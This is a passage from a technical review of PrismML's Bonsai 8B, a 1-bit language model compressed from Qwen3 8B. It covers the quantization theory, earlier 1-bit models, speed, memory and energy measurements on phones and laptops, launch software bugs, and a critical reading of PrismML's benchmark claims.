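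To see why this works, suppose two inputs are 3 and 1, and the output should be 4, so that 3w₁ + w₂ = 4. The usual penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A penalty on the largest weight is smallest when both weights are 1, because the second weight can grow to match the first without increasing this penalty, which allows the first to shrink. Both weights can then be stored exactly with one bit each and a shared scale.

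Ghane and colleagues proved that the usual squared penalty gives the lowest classification error in their setting when it is very strong. But the penalty on the largest weight often did almost as well, and its solutions could be compressed to one bit per weight with little loss. Experiments on images of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The theory assumes many more weights than training examples, whereas Alibaba trained its 8-billion-weight model on about 4,400 tokens per weight. The three researchers also wrote that how much one-bit weights reduce performance remained an open question for machine learning in general.

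The second paper, *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2025), has a more striking result, but its model is less like a real language model. The paper proves that reducing every layer but the last to one bit causes no loss of accuracy as the network becomes very wide. In this model, the hidden weights are random numbers, and only the last layer, which stays at full precision, is trained. Random weights affect the result only through their overall statistics, and random signs of the right size have the same statistics. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, training has stored knowledge in the hidden weights, so replacing them with random signs would erase it. PrismML also reduced the last layer to one bit, which the theorem doesn't cover.

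Two of PrismML's founders have worked together on a training method that might connect this theory to practice. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, by Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, studies mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes ordinary gradient descent. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the choice of algorithm determines which set training finds. Akhtiamov and colleagues explain that, for linear models, mirror descent finds the set closest to the starting point, using a measure of distance the developer chooses. A measure that penalizes large weights very heavily would behave much like the penalty on the largest weight and favour weights of equal size.

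Other researchers have already applied mirror descent to quantization. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* proves that the tanh method described above is a form of mirror descent. Because PrismML's founders are experts in mirror descent and it suits quantization well, it is a more plausible ingredient of Bonsai 8B than Optimal Brain Surgeon. But this is still a guess based on the founders' publications.

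### Earlier 1-bit models

In 2015, Matthieu Courbariaux, Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Pierre David introduced BinaryConnect, which trained small image-recognition networks with binary weights (−1 or 1) while keeping more precise copies of the weights for the updates. The networks came close to the best results of the time on simple image sets. A year later, XNOR-Net added a scale equal to the average absolute value of the precise weights. The same rule minimizes the rounding error in Bonsai's format.

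Microsoft researchers introduced binary weights to large language models in October 2023 with BitNet. They trained models of up to 30 billion weights from scratch, mainly to study how performance changed with size, and did not release them. In February 2024 they introduced BitNet b1.58, which added zero as a third value. At 3 billion weights, it matched a 16-bit model they had trained on the same text. Microsoft also called these ternary models "1-bit", so the term can now mean either binary or ternary weights.

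Other groups compressed existing models. OneBit, also from early 2024, stored each matrix as signs plus two lists of 16-bit scales, then used distillation to recover the original's behaviour. It kept at least 81% of the performance of Meta's LLaMA models, at sizes up to 13 billion weights. BiLLM used no training. Instead, it used the Hessian to find the most important weights, gave those a second binary correction and compensated for errors as GPTQ does, so it extended the approach in Hassibi and Stork's paper to 1-bit models. BiLLM did considerable damage to the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 2, raising its perplexity from about 3.3 to 8.4 on a standard set of text.

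FBI-LLM, published in July 2024, combined two of these approaches. It trained binary models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch, using a full-precision model as the teacher. In September 2024 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, released a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that it had converted to ternary weights by training it further on 100 billion tokens. PrismML probably took the same route later, but with 1-bit weights.

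The strongest predecessor is BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Microsoft released in April 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. It has about 2 billion ternary weights and was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, then tuned to follow instructions. Because its embeddings stay at 16 bits, the download is about 1.2 GB. That is slightly larger than Bonsai 8B, which has four times as many weights.

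| Model | Year | Values per weight | Starting point | Weights in largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet | 2023 | 2 | From scratch | 30 billion |
| BitNet b1.58 | 2024 | 3 | From scratch | 3.9 billion |
| OneBit | 2024 | 2 | Existing model | 13 billion |
| BiLLM | 2024 | 2, with corrections | Existing model | 70 billion |
| FBI-LLM | 2024 | 2 | From scratch | 7 billion |
| Llama 3 8B, ternary version | 2024 | 3 | Existing model | 8 billion |
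| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2025 | 3 | From scratch | 2 billion |
| Bonsai 8B | 2026 | 2 | Existing model | 8.19 billion |

Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, an article about one of PrismML's later models, points out that training from scratch requires a complete new run for every model, while a company that can compress existing models can use each new release from Alibaba or anyone else. PrismML has since derived its first 27-billion-weight model from a newer Qwen. The article also puts the largest native 1-bit models at roughly 2 billion weights, which is right for Microsoft's public releases but overlooks FBI-LLM and the original BitNet experiments.

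### Which "first" claim holds up

PrismML's headline, "World's First 1-Bit AI Model", is false. BinaryConnect was a 1-bit AI model from 2015, and BitNet was a 1-bit language model from 2023. Five months before the launch, Akhtiamov, Hassibi and colleagues acknowledged that methods such as BitNet and BitNet b1.58 had produced "one-bit language models with comparable performance" to others of their size.

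The more careful claim, that PrismML made the first *commercially viable* 1-bit language models, depends on what counts as 1-bit and as viable. If ternary models count as 1-bit, as they did in Hassibi's paper, BitNet b1.58 2B4T is a serious counterexample. Businesses could legally build products on it almost a year before Bonsai 8B came out. PrismML could reply that a model with 2 billion weights is too weak for most products, and Microsoft itself advised against commercial use without further testing and development.

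PrismML's claim is much stronger if only two-valued weights count. BitNet's original models were never publicly available. BiLLM caused a severe loss of quality. OneBit and FBI-LLM left the embeddings and output head at higher precision, which would triple the file size of a model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions. None of the earlier models in the table combines binary weights in every large matrix, about 8 billion weights, training to follow instructions and a licence for commercial use. Bonsai 8B appears to be the first that does, and PrismML's claim holds up only in this narrower form.

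It is harder to settle whether that makes the model commercially viable, because PrismML never defined the term. In the draft announcement left on its website, PrismML called the model "production-ready" instead. It also claimed there that the model outperformed Llama 8B and Marin 8B, but put the word "placeholders" in brackets after their names, so it apparently wrote the claim before deciding which models to compare.

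## Speed, memory and energy on phones and laptops

Bonsai 8B generates text faster than a 16-bit model mainly because the chip has fewer bytes to read. For every token, the processor fetches nearly all the weights from memory and uses each one for a single multiplication and addition. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they read memory, so they spend most of that time waiting for the next weights to arrive. This sets a limit on the speed:

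tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights,

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

Apple (2024) gives a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second for the M4 Pro, a chip it sells in laptops and small desktops. For a 16-bit model of 16.38 GB, the limit is 273/16.38, or about 17 tokens per second, and PrismML measured 16. Bonsai 8B takes up 1.28 GB in Apple's MLX format, which raises the limit to 273/1.28, or about 213 tokens per second, but PrismML measured only 131. On the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that reads about 1,008 GB per second, the 16-bit model also runs close to its limit and Bonsai 8B falls well short.

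| Chip and model | Software | Limit (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, 16-bit model | MLX | 16.7 | 16 | 96% |
| M4 Pro, Bonsai 8B | MLX | 213 | 131 | 61% |
| M4 Pro, Bonsai 8B | llama.cpp | 237 | 85 | 36% |
| RTX 4090, 16-bit model | llama.cpp | 61.5 | 59 | 96% |
| RTX 4090, Bonsai 8B | llama.cpp | 877 | 368 | 42% |

PrismML made all the measurements, but the 16-bit speed on the RTX 4090 comes from bopi-bot's summary of the white paper. The true limits are slightly higher because the network reads only one row of the embedding table for each token and skips the rest, which is about 8% of the file.

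The speed gain over a 4-bit model is smaller. In MLX's usual 4-bit format, a model of this shape takes up about 4.6 GB, so the M4 Pro can't run it faster than 59 tokens per second. Bonsai 8B is at least 2.2 times as fast as this 4-bit model when Bonsai runs on MLX, and at least 1.4 times as fast when it runs on llama.cpp.

### Why a 14-fold cut in size gives a 6- to 8-fold gain

At a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, reading Bonsai 8B's 1.28 GB of weights takes 4.7 milliseconds. The model generates 131 tokens per second, or one every 7.6 milliseconds, so about 3 milliseconds per token go to something other than reading weights. That makes each token take over 60% longer than reading the weights alone. The same 3 milliseconds would add only 5% for a 16-bit model with as many parameters, whose weights take 60 milliseconds to read.

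Much of this time is fixed overhead. The 36 layers must run one after another, and the processor has to start several separate operations per layer, however few bytes they read. PrismML's smaller model, Bonsai 4B, has half as many weights, but the Qwen model it is based on also has 36 layers. According to PrismML's *Bonsai 4B gguf* (2026), Bonsai 4B generates 440 tokens per second on the RTX 4090. That is only 20% more than Bonsai 8B. Bonsai 8B takes 2.7 milliseconds per token, including 1.1 to read the weights, while Bonsai 4B takes 2.3, including 0.6 to read them. Everything else takes about 1.6 milliseconds in Bonsai 8B and 1.7 in Bonsai 4B.

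On the M4 Pro with MLX, Bonsai 4B is about as fast as Bonsai 8B. PrismML's *Bonsai 4B mlx 1bit* (2026) lists 132 tokens per second for the smaller model, compared with 131 for the larger one. Halving the weights should have saved over 2 milliseconds per token, so either some fixed overhead takes up most of the time per token or PrismML tested the two models under different conditions.

Speed also depends on the software. Bonsai 8B runs 1.5 times as fast with MLX as with llama.cpp on the same M4 Pro. Memory bandwidth can't explain the difference, because the MLX file is larger. The llama.cpp routines must be less efficient on Apple's chips, so a software update could make the model considerably faster without changing its weights.

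PrismML's largest speedup comes mostly from Bonsai 8B fitting in the graphics chip's memory. On a laptop with an RTX 3060 graphics chip, bopi-bot lists 81 tokens per second for Bonsai 8B and 3.5 for the 16-bit model, a 23-fold gain. The 16-bit model doesn't fit in that chip's own memory, so the slower main processor and its memory handle part of the work. A 4-bit model would fit, so Bonsai's speedup over it would be much smaller.

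### Reading a prompt is barely faster

Before a model can answer, it has to process the user's text. The tokens in that text are all known in advance, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for hundreds of tokens. Arithmetic then limits the speed, and Bonsai 8B needs about as much of it as the 16-bit model.

PrismML tested prompt processing with 512-token prompts. On the M4 Pro with MLX, Bonsai 8B processed 472 tokens per second and the 16-bit model processed 434. With llama.cpp, the figures were 498 and 490. At 434 tokens per second, a 512-token prompt takes 1.18 seconds. Reading all the 16-bit weights once takes 0.06 seconds of that, so the prompt would finish only 5% sooner if the reading took no time. With llama.cpp, PrismML measured the same speed for Bonsai 4B and its 16-bit counterpart, 915 tokens per second.

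The overall gain therefore depends heavily on the task. If PrismML's measured speeds hold, a 16-bit model on an M4 Pro would take 4.6 seconds to read a 2,000-token document and 12.5 seconds to write a 200-token summary, or 17.1 seconds in total. Bonsai 8B would take 4.2 seconds to read and 1.5 to write, or 5.8 in total after rounding. It would finish the whole task about three times as fast, even though it writes about eight times as fast.

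This makes one of PrismML's launch demonstrations look unrepresentative. PrismML simulated 50 tasks of summarizing and assigning support tickets, and the 16-bit model finished 6 of them in the time Bonsai 8B took for all 50, which is about an eightfold gain, the same as for generation alone. Either the tickets must have been very short compared with the answers, or the simulation must have left out most of the reading. Agents, which are programs that work through many steps on their own, usually read far more text than they write.

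### On the iPhone

On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, PrismML used a 4-bit model as the baseline. Bonsai 8B generated 44 tokens per second and the 4-bit model 14, which makes Bonsai 3.1 times as fast. The two models again processed the prompt at almost the same speed, with Bonsai at 377 tokens per second and the 4-bit model at 348.

A 4-bit model of about 4.6 GB is 3.6 times the size of Bonsai's MLX weights, so most of the saving in size becomes a gain in speed on the phone. This is because the phone's memory is slower than the M4 Pro's. The 4-bit model generates 14 tokens per second, which requires reading at least 64 GB of weights per second. If that is near the phone's limit, reading Bonsai's weights takes up to 20 of the 23 milliseconds it needs per token, and fixed overhead takes a much smaller share of the time than on the M4 Pro.

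PrismML also showed Bonsai 8B running at about 40 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro, compared with 23 for a 16-bit model with 1 billion weights. Bonsai 8B has eight times as many weights but runs faster because its file is smaller.

Most adults read about four words, or five to six tokens, per second, so a 4-bit model running at 14 tokens per second already writes faster than they can read. In ordinary conversation, the 1-bit model's extra speed would be pleasant but hardly essential. It matters more when the model has to write something long or work through several steps before showing a result. Many users may benefit more from the memory the 1-bit model frees, because a 4-bit model takes up more than a third of the working memory even on a 12 GB phone.

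### Energy per token falls while power rises

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so multiplying the energy per token by the number of tokens per second gives the power draw. PrismML reports energy in milliwatt-hours (mWh), and 1 mWh is 3.6 joules. On the M4 Pro with MLX, Bonsai 8B used 0.074 mWh per token:

0.074 × 3.6 × 131 ≈ 35 watts.

The 16-bit model used 0.415 mWh per token, which gives

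0.415 × 3.6 × 16 ≈ 24 watts.

The chip therefore draws nearly 50% more power while running Bonsai 8B, but it uses less energy per token because it generates each one about eight times faster. The table gives the same calculation for PrismML's other tests, with the RTX 4090 figures again from bopi-bot.

| Device | Energy per token, Bonsai 8B | Energy per token, baseline | Energy ratio | Power, Bonsai 8B | Power, baseline |
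|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | 0.074 mWh | 0.415 mWh (16-bit) | 5.6 | 35 W | 24 W |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | 0.091 mWh | 0.471 mWh (16-bit) | 5.2 | 28 W | 27 W |
| RTX 4090 | 0.276 mWh | 1.134 mWh (16-bit) | 4.1 | 366 W | 241 W |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | about 0.068 mWh | about 0.143 mWh (4-bit) | 2.1 | 11 W | 7 W |

bopi-bot gives slightly lower power figures for the M4 Pro with MLX, 31.9 and 23.3 watts, and explains the increase by the extra work of unpacking the weights. With a 16-bit model, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. With Bonsai 8B, the data arrives in a compact form and they have much more to do per byte.

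*HoliBench* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing models on small devices and servers, reports independent tests of other models in which each of four devices drew roughly the same average power whichever model it ran. Energy use was therefore proportional to time. Bonsai 8B fits that rule with llama.cpp on the M4 Pro, where it draws almost the same power as the 16-bit model. But with MLX, and on the RTX 4090, the rule would overestimate the energy saving by about half.

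PrismML's headline figure of 4 to 5 times better energy efficiency is a fair, even slightly cautious, summary of the tests against 16-bit models. The phone result is weaker. PrismML estimated the phone's energy use with Xcode Power Profiler, an Apple developer tool, rather than metering it. The company also gives two figures for the 4-bit baseline, about 0.143 mWh per token on the download page and 0.132 in its documentation, so Bonsai is between 1.9 and 2.1 times as efficient as that baseline. The documentation wrongly cites this comparison with a 4-bit model as its example of a "4 to 5x" advantage over 16-bit models.

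At 0.068 mWh per token, a 500-token answer would use 34 mWh, or about 0.2% of the phone's battery, which holds roughly 19 watt-hours. A full charge would last for about 280,000 tokens, or less than two hours of continuous generation. A phone probably could not sustain that speed, because 11 watts is a lot of heat for a device without a fan. If PrismML used the same 128-token test on the phone as on the Mac, the test lasted three seconds, too short for overheating to slow the phone down.

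These figures also cover only generation. Bonsai 8B probably saves little energy when processing prompts, because it does so at nearly the same speed as the models it was compared with.

### Memory grows with the length of the text

The weights take up 1.15 GB however long the conversation is, but the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, grows with every token. Attention in each layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The KV cache stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, so the model doesn't have to recompute them every time. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information to pass on.

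Each of the 36 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The total is

36 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token,

or about 0.147 MB. PrismML's *Troubleshooting* lists the same amount as 144 KiB. It would be four times as much if Alibaba had not designed the network so that 32 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, share 8 sets of keys and values.

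After about 7,800 tokens, or nearly 6,000 English words, the cache is as large as the weights. The model's native limit is 16,384 tokens, which need 2.4 GB of cache. PrismML extended that limit to 65,536 tokens, which need 9.7 GB, more than eight times the size of the weights. PrismML's *Bonsai Demo*, the instructions for its demonstration software, estimates total memory use at about 2.5 GB for 8,192 tokens, 5.9 GB for 32,768 and 10.5 GB for 65,536. Even an iPhone with 12 GB of memory therefore can't run the model at the full length.

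The cache also slows the model down, because the chip has to read all of it for every new token. A user tested Bonsai 8B's speed with oMLX, a program for Apple computers, and submitted the results to oMLX's community benchmarks. The test machine had 32 GB of memory and an M5, a newer but smaller chip than the M4 Pro. The third column below is calculated from the sizes of the MLX weights and the cache.

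| Tokens of context | Tokens per second | Weights plus cache | Peak memory measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 62.2 | 1.4 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 49.2 | 1.9 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 8,192 | 38.8 | 2.5 GB | 4.1 GB |
| 16,384 | 27.5 | 3.7 GB | 5.8 GB |
| 32,768 | 17.4 | 6.1 GB | 9.2 GB |
| 65,536 | 9.3 | 10.9 GB | 15.9 GB |

Each extra gigabyte of cache added 9 to 10 milliseconds per token, equivalent to reading the cache at 100 to 110 GB per second. The M5's memory bandwidth is 153 GB per second, so reading the cache is enough to explain most of the slowdown. At longer context lengths, peak memory was about 50% higher than the calculated total, presumably because the program needs room for temporary results. A phone may therefore run out of memory sooner than PrismML's estimates imply.

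A longer context also shrinks Bonsai's speed advantage, because a 16-bit or 4-bit version of the same network has an equally large cache. With 65,536 tokens of context, the 16-bit model reads 26.0 GB per token, a 4-bit model would read 14.3 GB, and Bonsai 8B reads 10.9 GB. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, Bonsai would be 2.4 times as fast as the 16-bit model and 1.3 times as fast as the 4-bit one. PrismML acknowledges that its published speeds are for short contexts and that generation slows as the cache grows.

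llama.cpp can store the cache in about 8 bits per number, which PrismML says roughly halves its size. At launch, a Hacker News user ran a public server on an RTX 3090 graphics card with a 4-bit cache and room for 65,500 tokens, using about 4 GB of memory in total. The server generated about 190 tokens per second after a 700-token input and 135 after one of more than 6,400, though other people may have been using it at the same time. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, advised the user to keep the cache at full precision. Gerganov gave no reason, but rounding the cache adds errors to a model whose weights already have many.

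### What the kernels do

All these gains depend on kernels, the low-level routines that carry out each operation on a particular chip. A kernel for Bonsai 8B reads each group's packed bits and scale into the small, very fast storage next to the arithmetic units and unpacks them there into 16-bit weights during the matrix multiplication. It never writes the 16-bit weights to main memory.

Unpacking the weights in main memory would cancel the memory and speed savings of the 1-bit format. If a program did this for every token, it would read 1.15 GB of packed weights, write 16.38 GB of expanded ones and then read those back. This 34 GB of traffic per token would limit an M4 Pro to 8 tokens per second, half the speed of the 16-bit model. If the program instead expanded the weights once, when it loaded the file, the model would be as large and slow as a 16-bit one but still have the lower accuracy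 of Bonsai 8B. Unpacking doesn't change the model's answers, so the main signs of it, according to PrismML, are slow generation and several gigabytes of unexplained memory use.

Each type of chip needs its own kernels. According to bopi-bot, PrismML wrote four sets: one for Nvidia graphics cards, one for llama.cpp on Apple chips, one for MLX on Macs, and one for iPhones and iPads.

The M5 test suggests that the MLX kernels could be made faster. Generating four answers at once raised the total speed by only 12%, from 62.2 to 69.7 tokens per second. If reading the weights were the main limit, the speed should have risen severalfold, because a program can use each weight it fetches for all four answers, as it does for the tokens of a prompt. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the small gain, since the chip processed prompts at up to 453 tokens per second. More likely, the software unpacked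 the weights separately for each answer. This makes little difference to one person chatting on a laptop, but it would matter for an app that runs several tasks in parallel.

PrismML attributes the gains mainly to the model's smaller memory footprint, and not yet to the simpler arithmetic that 1-bit weights allow. Current chips have no circuits designed for such weights.

### Problems at launch

PrismML wrote in its press release that the model was "optimized for low-latency inference on consumer-grade CPUs, NPUs, and edge GPUs". CPUs are the main processors of ordinary computers, and many new laptops and phones also have NPUs, which are chips for running neural networks. The claim was reasonable for graphics chips (GPUs) but wrong for CPUs on the day of release, and PrismML's later lists of supported hardware don't include NPUs.

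Several people on Hacker News got nonsense from the model when they ran it with PrismML's modified llama.cpp. One of them found that the instructions didn't tell users to switch to a particular branch, or version, of the code before building it. Switching branches didn't fix the problem on a CPU, so the user had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for the fault. Claude found that the CPU code converted a fractional number to a whole number, which turned it into roughly zero. The model worked properly after a fix. The user didn't identify the number, but if it was a scale, such as the 0.0185 in the earlier example, the error would have reduced an entire group of weights to roughly zero.

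One user ran Bonsai 8B on a 2018 laptop without a graphics card and got 0.6 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would have taken 14 minutes. PrismML's CPU kernel didn't use AVX2, a set of instructions that lets most Intel and AMD processors handle many numbers at once. The user added AVX2 support and reached about 12 tokens per second.

Trillim (2026), which develops a rival program for running models on CPUs, confirmed the fault nine days after the launch. It found PrismML's version too slow on an Intel laptop to be worth reporting. With fixes that PrismML had not yet merged, that version generated 10 tokens per second, slightly more than the 8.65 of Trillim's own program. Trillim has an interest in the comparison, but this result favours PrismML's software.

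Processing prompts is a bigger problem on such a laptop. Even the patched version of PrismML's software handled only 18 prompt tokens per second, so a 2,000-token document would take almost two minutes before the answer began. Trillim's program processed 26 tokens per second, which would still mean a wait of about 77 seconds.

Trillim's tests on the CPU cores of an M3 Ultra, a much larger Apple chip, show that memory bandwidth does not always limit generation speed. With PrismML's software, generation rose from 3.8 tokens per second on one thread (roughly, one core) to 24.6 on eight and 46.0 on twenty. If bandwidth had been the limit, adding cores after the first few would have made little difference. The M3 Ultra can read 819 GB per second, enough in principle for about 700 tokens per second. The small file makes the model possible to run on a CPU, but unpacking and adding up the weights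 takes so long that generation is far slower than the bandwidth formula predicts.

Other users couldn't load the model in LM Studio, a popular desktop app, because it uses the standard versions of llama.cpp and MLX, which didn't yet support the format. These users could install PrismML's modified software instead or, from 9 April, use Trillim's program. iPhone users had an easier time because PrismML had arranged for an existing app, Locally AI, to include the model.

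### Software support since then

By May 2026 the standard version of llama.cpp ran Bonsai 8B on CPUs, Apple's graphics chips and Nvidia's cards, and on other graphics cards through Vulkan, a common programming interface for graphics hardware. An outside contributor supplied the Vulkan kernels. Faster routines for Intel and AMD processors were then still awaiting approval, but PrismML listed them as merged by July. Programs built on a recent enough version of llama.cpp, including Ollama, can therefore run the 1-bit model.

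MLX has been slower to add support for 1-bit weights. In July, its standard version still didn't support them, and users had to install PrismML's modified copy. PrismML's best figure, 131 tokens per second on the M4 Pro, requires MLX, so Mac users who stayed with standard software could expect something closer to the 85 that PrismML measured with llama.cpp.

Standard llama.cpp supports PrismML's newer Bonsai 2 models from build b11555 onward, but earlier builds load the model files without an error and then produce gibberish, according to *llama.cpp*, a November 2026 page in PrismML's documentation.

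## PrismML's benchmark results and its measure of intelligence per gigabyte

PrismML tested twelve models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that a program can mark automatically. Bonsai 8B averaged 70.5, about 89% of the 79.3 averaged by Qwen3 8B, the model it apparently comes from. PrismML then divided a version of these averages by file size to get what it calls intelligence density, and by that measure Bonsai 8B is about eleven times better than Qwen3 8B. The density figure is much less informative than the scores.

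### How PrismML ran the tests

PrismML tested all twelve models, which have between 6 and 9 billion weights, in the same way. It ran them in vLLM, a program for serving language models, on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and used EvalScope, an open-source testing program, to run the tests and score the answers. According to bopi-bot's summary of the white paper, PrismML used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, and chose settings that stop vLLM's output from depending on how it groups requests. Repeating the tests with the same settings should therefore give nearly the same scores. For ordinary use, PrismML recommends a temperature of 0.5, at which the model sometimes outputs a less probable token, so users will see more variation.

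PrismML probably ran the H100 tests on a copy of the model with the weights unpacked to 16 bits, rather than on the 1.15 GB file. PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-AWQ-4-bit* explains that vLLM could not run 1-bit weights directly. Unpacking doesn't change the answers, so the model should do about as well on a phone, unless the app also compresses the KV cache.

More importantly, bopi-bot reports that PrismML switched off thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models work through a problem at length before they start their answer. PrismML's launch post doesn't mention the mode. The models could still show their working in the answer itself, as they usually do on mathematics problems. Treating both models the same way is a fair test of how much accuracy compression loses, but it leaves out Qwen3 8B's best results. Sukthanker and Cameron, who left thinking on, found a gap of 25 points between the two models on MATH-500,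 compared with 18 in PrismML's test. PrismML tested its later 27-billion-weight model in thinking mode, according to LM Studio, so that model's average isn't directly comparable with Bonsai 8B's.

### What the six tests ask

MMLU-Redux tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. The questions come from the older MMLU, and researchers rechecked them by hand because some of the original answers were wrong.

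MuSR tests reasoning about stories of several hundred words. The model might have to work out which suspect committed a murder, where a character would look for an object that someone else has moved, or how to assign people to jobs. These questions are also multiple-choice.

GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems. A typical one would be, "Mia buys three boxes of 12 pencils, gives 8 away and splits the rest equally with her brother. How many does each of them get?" Only the model's final answer, which should be 14 here, is scored.

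HumanEval+ has 164 short programming tasks. Each describes a Python function for the model to write, and the testing software runs the model's code on many inputs to check its results. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words or using no commas.

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests tool use. The model receives a user's request and descriptions of the software tools it may call. In a simple example of such a task from PrismML's documentation for its 27-billion-weight model, the user asks about the weather in Lisbon, and the available tool, get_weather, needs a city name. The right response is a structured request that calls get_weather with the city set to "Lisbon". The model fails if it names the wrong tool, leaves out the city or just writes a sentence about the weather. PrismML used the third version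 of BFCL, which also has longer tasks that need several calls during a conversation.

### An uneven loss

The scores below come from PrismML's launch post. The last three columns are calculated from them.

| Test | Bonsai 8B | Qwen3 8B | Points lost | Bonsai's errors per Qwen3 error | Bonsai's rank among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 65.7 | 83.0 | 17.3 | 2.0 | 10th |
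| MuSR (reasoning) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 9th |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 88.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 7th |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.8 | 82.3 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 6th |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.8 | 81.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 4th |
| BFCL (tool use) | 65.7 | 81.0 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 4th |
| Average | 70.5 | 79.3 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 5th |

Knowledge and tool use account for more than 60% of the lost points. On MMLU-Redux, Bonsai 8B gave twice as many wrong answers as Qwen3 8B and ranked tenth of twelve. A plausible reason is that this test depends on facts stored in the weights, and Bonsai 8B has a fourteenth as many bits to store them. In GSM8K and MuSR, most of the facts are in the question.

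The loss on MuSR looks small partly because random guessing would already score about 36, since some of the questions have only two or three options. Qwen3 8B scored 19 points above guessing and Bonsai 8B 14, so compression removed about a quarter of the original's advantage over chance. On MMLU-Redux, where guessing scores 25, it removed 30%. The two losses are therefore much more alike as shares of that advantage than they are in points, 5.0 on MuSR and 17.3 on MMLU-Redux.

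Some of the other differences are based on few questions. The HumanEval+ scores correspond to 135 correct programs for Qwen3 8B and 121 for Bonsai 8B. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the 1.7-point difference is about nine prompts, too few to show that either model follows instructions better. The losses on MMLU-Redux and BFCL are far too large to be due to chance.

The loss in tool use may be the most damaging commercially, because PrismML promotes the model for agents, and errors accumulate over many steps. If a job requires five tool calls, each call succeeds at the model's average BFCL rate, and any failure makes the whole job fail, Qwen3 8B would finish 35% of jobs (0.81⁵) and Bonsai 8B would finish 12% (0.657⁵). Real calls vary in difficulty and agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but a 15-point gap on single tasks can easily become much larger on whole jobs. In one early trial reported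 on Hacker News, Bonsai 8B failed 17 of 25 database tasks, and all 17 failures ended in bad tool calls.

In its launch post, PrismML faulted earlier low-bit models for weak instruction following and tool use, and claimed that "Bonsai changes that." The IFEval score supports this for simple instructions. PrismML's later advice was less confident about tool use. In July 2026, it recommended in its documentation that readers choose the 8B model over the 27B one if they didn't need "vision, tool calling, or 27B-scale reasoning". By October, PrismML had removed tool calling from that sentence without giving a reason.

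### Four more tests in the white paper

The launch post covers six benchmarks, but PrismML ran ten, according to bopi-bot's summary of the white paper. The summary needs a correction first. Its table prints Bonsai 8B's scores one row too low, which gives the model 19.8 on GSM8K and led bopi-bot to report a loss of 73 points there. Moved up one row, the column matches the launch post on five of its six tests, and the sixth score, for BFCL, is missing. With the launch post's BFCL score filled in, the ten scores average exactly 59.86, the number at the top of the misplaced column. The corrected scores for the other four tests are:

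| Test | Bonsai 8B | Qwen3 8B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 49.3 | 19.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 66.0 | 84.4 | 18.4 |
| MBPP+ (basic programming) | 59.8 | 73.5 | 13.7 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 19.8 | 27.2 | 7.4 |

Bonsai 8B lost an average of 14.7 points on these four tests, compared with 8.8 on the six in the launch post. Over all ten, it averaged 59.9 against 71.0 for Qwen3 8B, so it kept 84% of the original's score, down from 89% on the six. The launch post's selection therefore makes the model look better than the full set does.

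The extra tests also suggest that Bonsai 8B loses more as the tasks get harder. It lost 5 points on primary-school arithmetic but 18 on competition problems. It kept 98% of Qwen3 8B's score on IFEval but only 73% on IFBench, which uses kinds of instructions that are less likely to appear in models' training. The loss was worst on GPQA Diamond, where Bonsai 8B scored 30.0 and Qwen3 8B scored 49.3. The test has 198 science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25. Bonsai 8B got only about ten more questions right than that, which could happen by luck, while Qwen3 8B's score is too high to explain by luck.

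### "Competitive" and "matching"

In its launch post, PrismML calls Bonsai 8B "competitive" with leading 16-bit models of its size. This is fair if it refers to the whole group, since Bonsai 8B ranked fifth of twelve, half a point behind Mistral's Ministral3 8B in third place and 3.7 points above the average of the other eleven models. On the download page, PrismML makes the stronger claim that the model is "matching full-precision 8B models". Bonsai 8B does match a typical model in the table, but Qwen3 8B scored higher on every test.

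Bonsai 8B could finish in the top half mainly because it was compressed from Qwen3 8B, the best model in the group. The median rival scored 67.1, so a compressed Qwen3 8B could lose up to 12 points and still beat most of the other models. Comparing Bonsai 8B with the other ten models helps someone choose which one to download, but it is poor evidence about the compression method. The method should be judged by how many points Bonsai 8B lost relative to Qwen3 8B.

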